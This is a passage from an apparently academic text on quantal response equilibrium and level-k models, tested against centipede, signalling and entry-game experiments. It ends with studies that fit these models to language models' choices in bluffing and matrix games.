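In a level-k model, level 0 players choose at random, level 1 players respond to level 0, level 2 players respond to level 1, and so on. Cognitive hierarchy models are similar, except that each player expects a mixture of all lower levels. In both models, players can respond perfectly to their beliefs and still be far from equilibrium because they underestimate the others. Logit equilibrium instead assumes that players have accurate beliefs but respond to them imperfectly.

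Many experiments cannot distinguish logit equilibrium from level-k models. In Ochs's game, a level 1 Row expects Left half the time, so she always chooses Up. A level 2 Row does the same, because a level 1 Column has no reason to prefer either action. Row switches to Down only at level 3, where she expects a level 2 Column to choose Right. A population of mostly low-level players therefore chooses Up more than half the time, as logit players do.

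Across ten data sets of two-player, one-shot games, a hybrid model called quantal level-k predicts unseen choices best. Its players reason in levels but also respond noisily, and it outperforms logit equilibrium and the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models that lack this combination. The result favours models that combine noisy choice with inaccurate beliefs. It is weaker evidence about how people think, because the parameter values that predict best do not fit the model's interpretation of those parameters.

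Another way to combine the approaches is to give players different values of λ and let each believe the others are less precise. Beliefs about other people's skill matter in some games. In a race game where one player has a sure way to win, experienced players were more willing to give it up and gamble on a larger prize when they knew their opponent was a beginner. They did the same after merely watching the opponent play against a computer. A model in which players look only a few moves ahead, and are unsure how far their opponents look, fits these data better than AQRE or a level-k model for games with several moves.

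### The centipede game again

The centipede game was the original test of AQRE. In McKelvey and Palfrey's 1992 experiment, the first player could take 40 cents and leave 10 for the other, or pass. Each pass doubled both amounts and gave the other player the chance to take the larger one. In the four-move version, the first player got $6.40 and the second $1.60 if both always passed. In the six-move version, they got $25.60 and $6.40.

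McKelvey and Palfrey returned to these data in 1998 and concluded that AQRE could account for behaviour they had previously explained by altruism. James Friedman and Claudio Mezzetti found some errors in the 1998 paper's tables. *Erratum to: Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2015) corrects the numbers for a model that combines noisy choice with a small share of altruists who always pass. The AQRE results did not change. The next table shows how often players took at each move of the shorter game.

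| Move | Times reached | Observed | AQRE | AQRE with altruists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 281 | 0.071 | 0.246 | 0.085 |
| Second | 261 | 0.383 | 0.315 | 0.314 |
| Third | 161 | 0.644 | 0.683 | 0.779 |
| Fourth | 57 | 0.754 | 0.938 | 0.937 |

AQRE correctly predicts that taking becomes more common as the game goes on. It does far better than a model in which people either follow the Nash equilibrium or choose at random, because that model fits best when everyone chooses at random at every move. But AQRE predicts more than three times as much taking at the first move as was observed. In the six-move game, it predicts that about 66 of the 281 first movers would take, but only 2 did.

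The model with altruists needs only 4 per cent of players to be altruists in the four-move game and 3 per cent in the six-move game. These few altruists have a large effect because a selfish player may pass early to be mistaken for one, or in the hope of having met one. Adding them takes one extra parameter and raises the log-likelihood from −424.9 to −402.5 in the four-move game and from −534.0 to −454.4 in the six-move game. Altruism is therefore still needed to explain play, even though AQRE can produce a lot of passing without it.

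The estimate of λ, measured per dollar, also varies, from 1.70 in the four-move game to 0.61 in the six-move game, and McKelvey and Palfrey's intervals for the two are far apart. The same λ in both games would have implied more careful play in the longer one than the players showed, because its prizes are much larger.

### Signals and threats

McKelvey and Palfrey's 1998 paper also tested AQRE on signalling games from earlier experiments by Banks and colleagues and by Brandts and Holt. In a signalling game, one player has private information and chooses a message, and the other responds to it. Such games often have several sequential equilibria, because almost any response to an unexpected message can be sensible under some interpretation of it.

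The usual way to choose between equilibria is the intuitive criterion, under which the receiver should not attribute an unexpected message to a sender who could not gain from it. In AQRE, the receiver's beliefs depend instead on how often each kind of sender would choose the message by mistake. The equilibrium AQRE selects predicted patterns in both experiments, even where it contradicts the intuitive criterion. These predictions test AQRE better than fitting λ does, because the selected equilibrium depends only on the game.

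Experiments can also test AQRE's prediction that play depends on how the game tree is drawn. Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson (1994), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects*, gave people the same strategic problems either as a sequence of moves or as a single simultaneous choice. People were much more likely to make threats they would not want to carry out, and to fear such threats, when they saw the game as a single choice. The effect was strongest in the simplest games, where one would expect presentation to matter least.

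A small example shows why AQRE predicts this. Suppose A can stay out of B's market, which gives A 1 and B 3. If A enters, B can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or fight, which gives both nothing. With λ = 1, a B who decides after A has entered fights with probability 0.119, and A enters with probability 0.682. If both choose at the same time, planning to fight doesn't lower B's payoff when A stays out. B therefore plans to fight more often, with probability 0.219, and this threat reduces A's probability of entering to 0.637.

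*Evidence on the equivalence of the strategic and extensive form representation* (Cooper and Van Huyck, 2003) also found systematic differences between the two presentations in games where each player has two actions. But the presentation made little difference in the centipede experiments by Hu and colleagues.

### Which value of later play fits best

All these tests of AQRE assume policy-based values. The centipede data can also be used to test the other two assumptions, because the same player may move two or three times in a game. Each line of the following table has one free parameter, λ, fitted separately to each game by maximum likelihood.

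| Value of own later moves | Four moves: log-likelihood | First player takes at once | Six moves: log-likelihood | First player takes at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-based (AQRE) | −424.9 | 0.246 | −534.0 | 0.236 |
| Optimal | −417.2 | 0.210 | −504.2 | 0.176 |
| Soft | −408.4 | 0.169 | −471.9 | 0.121 |
| Observed | | 0.071 | | 0.007 |

Soft values fit best in both games, by a wide margin in the longer one. They make an early pass more attractive, because passing may give the player another decision later. The best-fitting λ is 1.65 in the four-move game and 0.58 in the six-move game, close to the AQRE estimates.

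This does not establish that people value later choices in this way. Passing also enlarges the pot for the other player, so what looks like soft values may be generosity. The last move helps separate the two because no decision follows it. In the four-move game, 14 of the 57 players who reached the last move passed, although this cost them $1.60. If these were all mistakes, λ would be 0.70, less than half the estimate from the whole game. In the six-move game, λ is 0.27 from the last move and about 0.6 from the whole game. No assumption about later play can explain this gap. Altruists can explain at least part of it, and the model that includes them fits both games better than soft values do. The differences in likelihood are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the same people played several times and their choices were not independent.

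A cleaner experiment would involve a single player and vary the number of actions available later. *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games* (Mookherjee and Sopher, 1997) compared strategically similar games with four and six actions per player and also varied the size of the payoffs. Play differed substantially from equilibrium, and a learning model in which people favour actions that have paid well in the past best explained how play changed over time. But the players moved simultaneously and never chose between a smaller and a larger menu of actions, so the experiment does not show how they would have valued either menu.

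None of these experiments compares the three values directly, but an experiment using the earlier choice between a sure payoff of 1 and a menu of 1 and 0 would. At λ = 1, adding a second 0 to the menu should lower the probability of choosing the menu from 0.433 to 0.396 under policy-based values, leave it at 0.5 under optimal values and raise it from 0.578 to 0.634 under soft values. The three predictions differ in direction, so the experiment would not require knowing λ exactly.

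### Language models as players

Researchers have recently begun fitting logit equilibrium to language models' choices. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven models play a bluffing game in which each player gets a private number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which claims to challenge. Their estimates of λ ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. They could not estimate λ for two other models because those models had often run out of space before answering and the software had filled in a fixed move for them.

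Even the five usable estimates of λ are hard to interpret. The estimation formula used different payoffs from the game the models played, and λ combines the randomness from the models' sampling temperature with any imprecision in their judgement. Assuming that each model bluffs at its own constant rate predicted new choices at least as well as any version of logit equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried. That rate could depend on the wording. When they described the same incentives more formally, GPT-4o-mini went from bluffing on 8 per cent of its low numbers to 67 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 59 per cent.

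In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) collected 201,600 decisions from six of OpenAI's GPT-5 models in the twelve Selten–Chmura games. They propose an alternative to logit equilibrium that allows the players' choices to be correlated. It starts from correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody can gain by ignoring the advice. Their version lets players gain up to a certain amount, called the slack, by ignoring the advice, and selects the most random joint behaviour within this limit. The next table gives the average KL divergence between observed and fitted behaviour, where lower is better.

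| Players | Correlated version | Logit equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Two AI models | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| A person and an AI model | 0.100 | 0.089 |

Both concepts describe people far better than they describe the AI models. The correlated version has an advantage because it has a separate slack for every action of every player. This gives it four free parameters in a game with only four outcomes, while logit equilibrium has one, and Zhao and colleagues evaluated each on the same data they had fitted it to. With a single slack for all actions, its divergence for two people is 0.007, which is still lower than for logit. For the last row, Zhao and colleagues combined the frequencies of people and AI models from separate games instead of having them play each other. This makes the two players' choices independent by construction, as logit equilibrium assumes.
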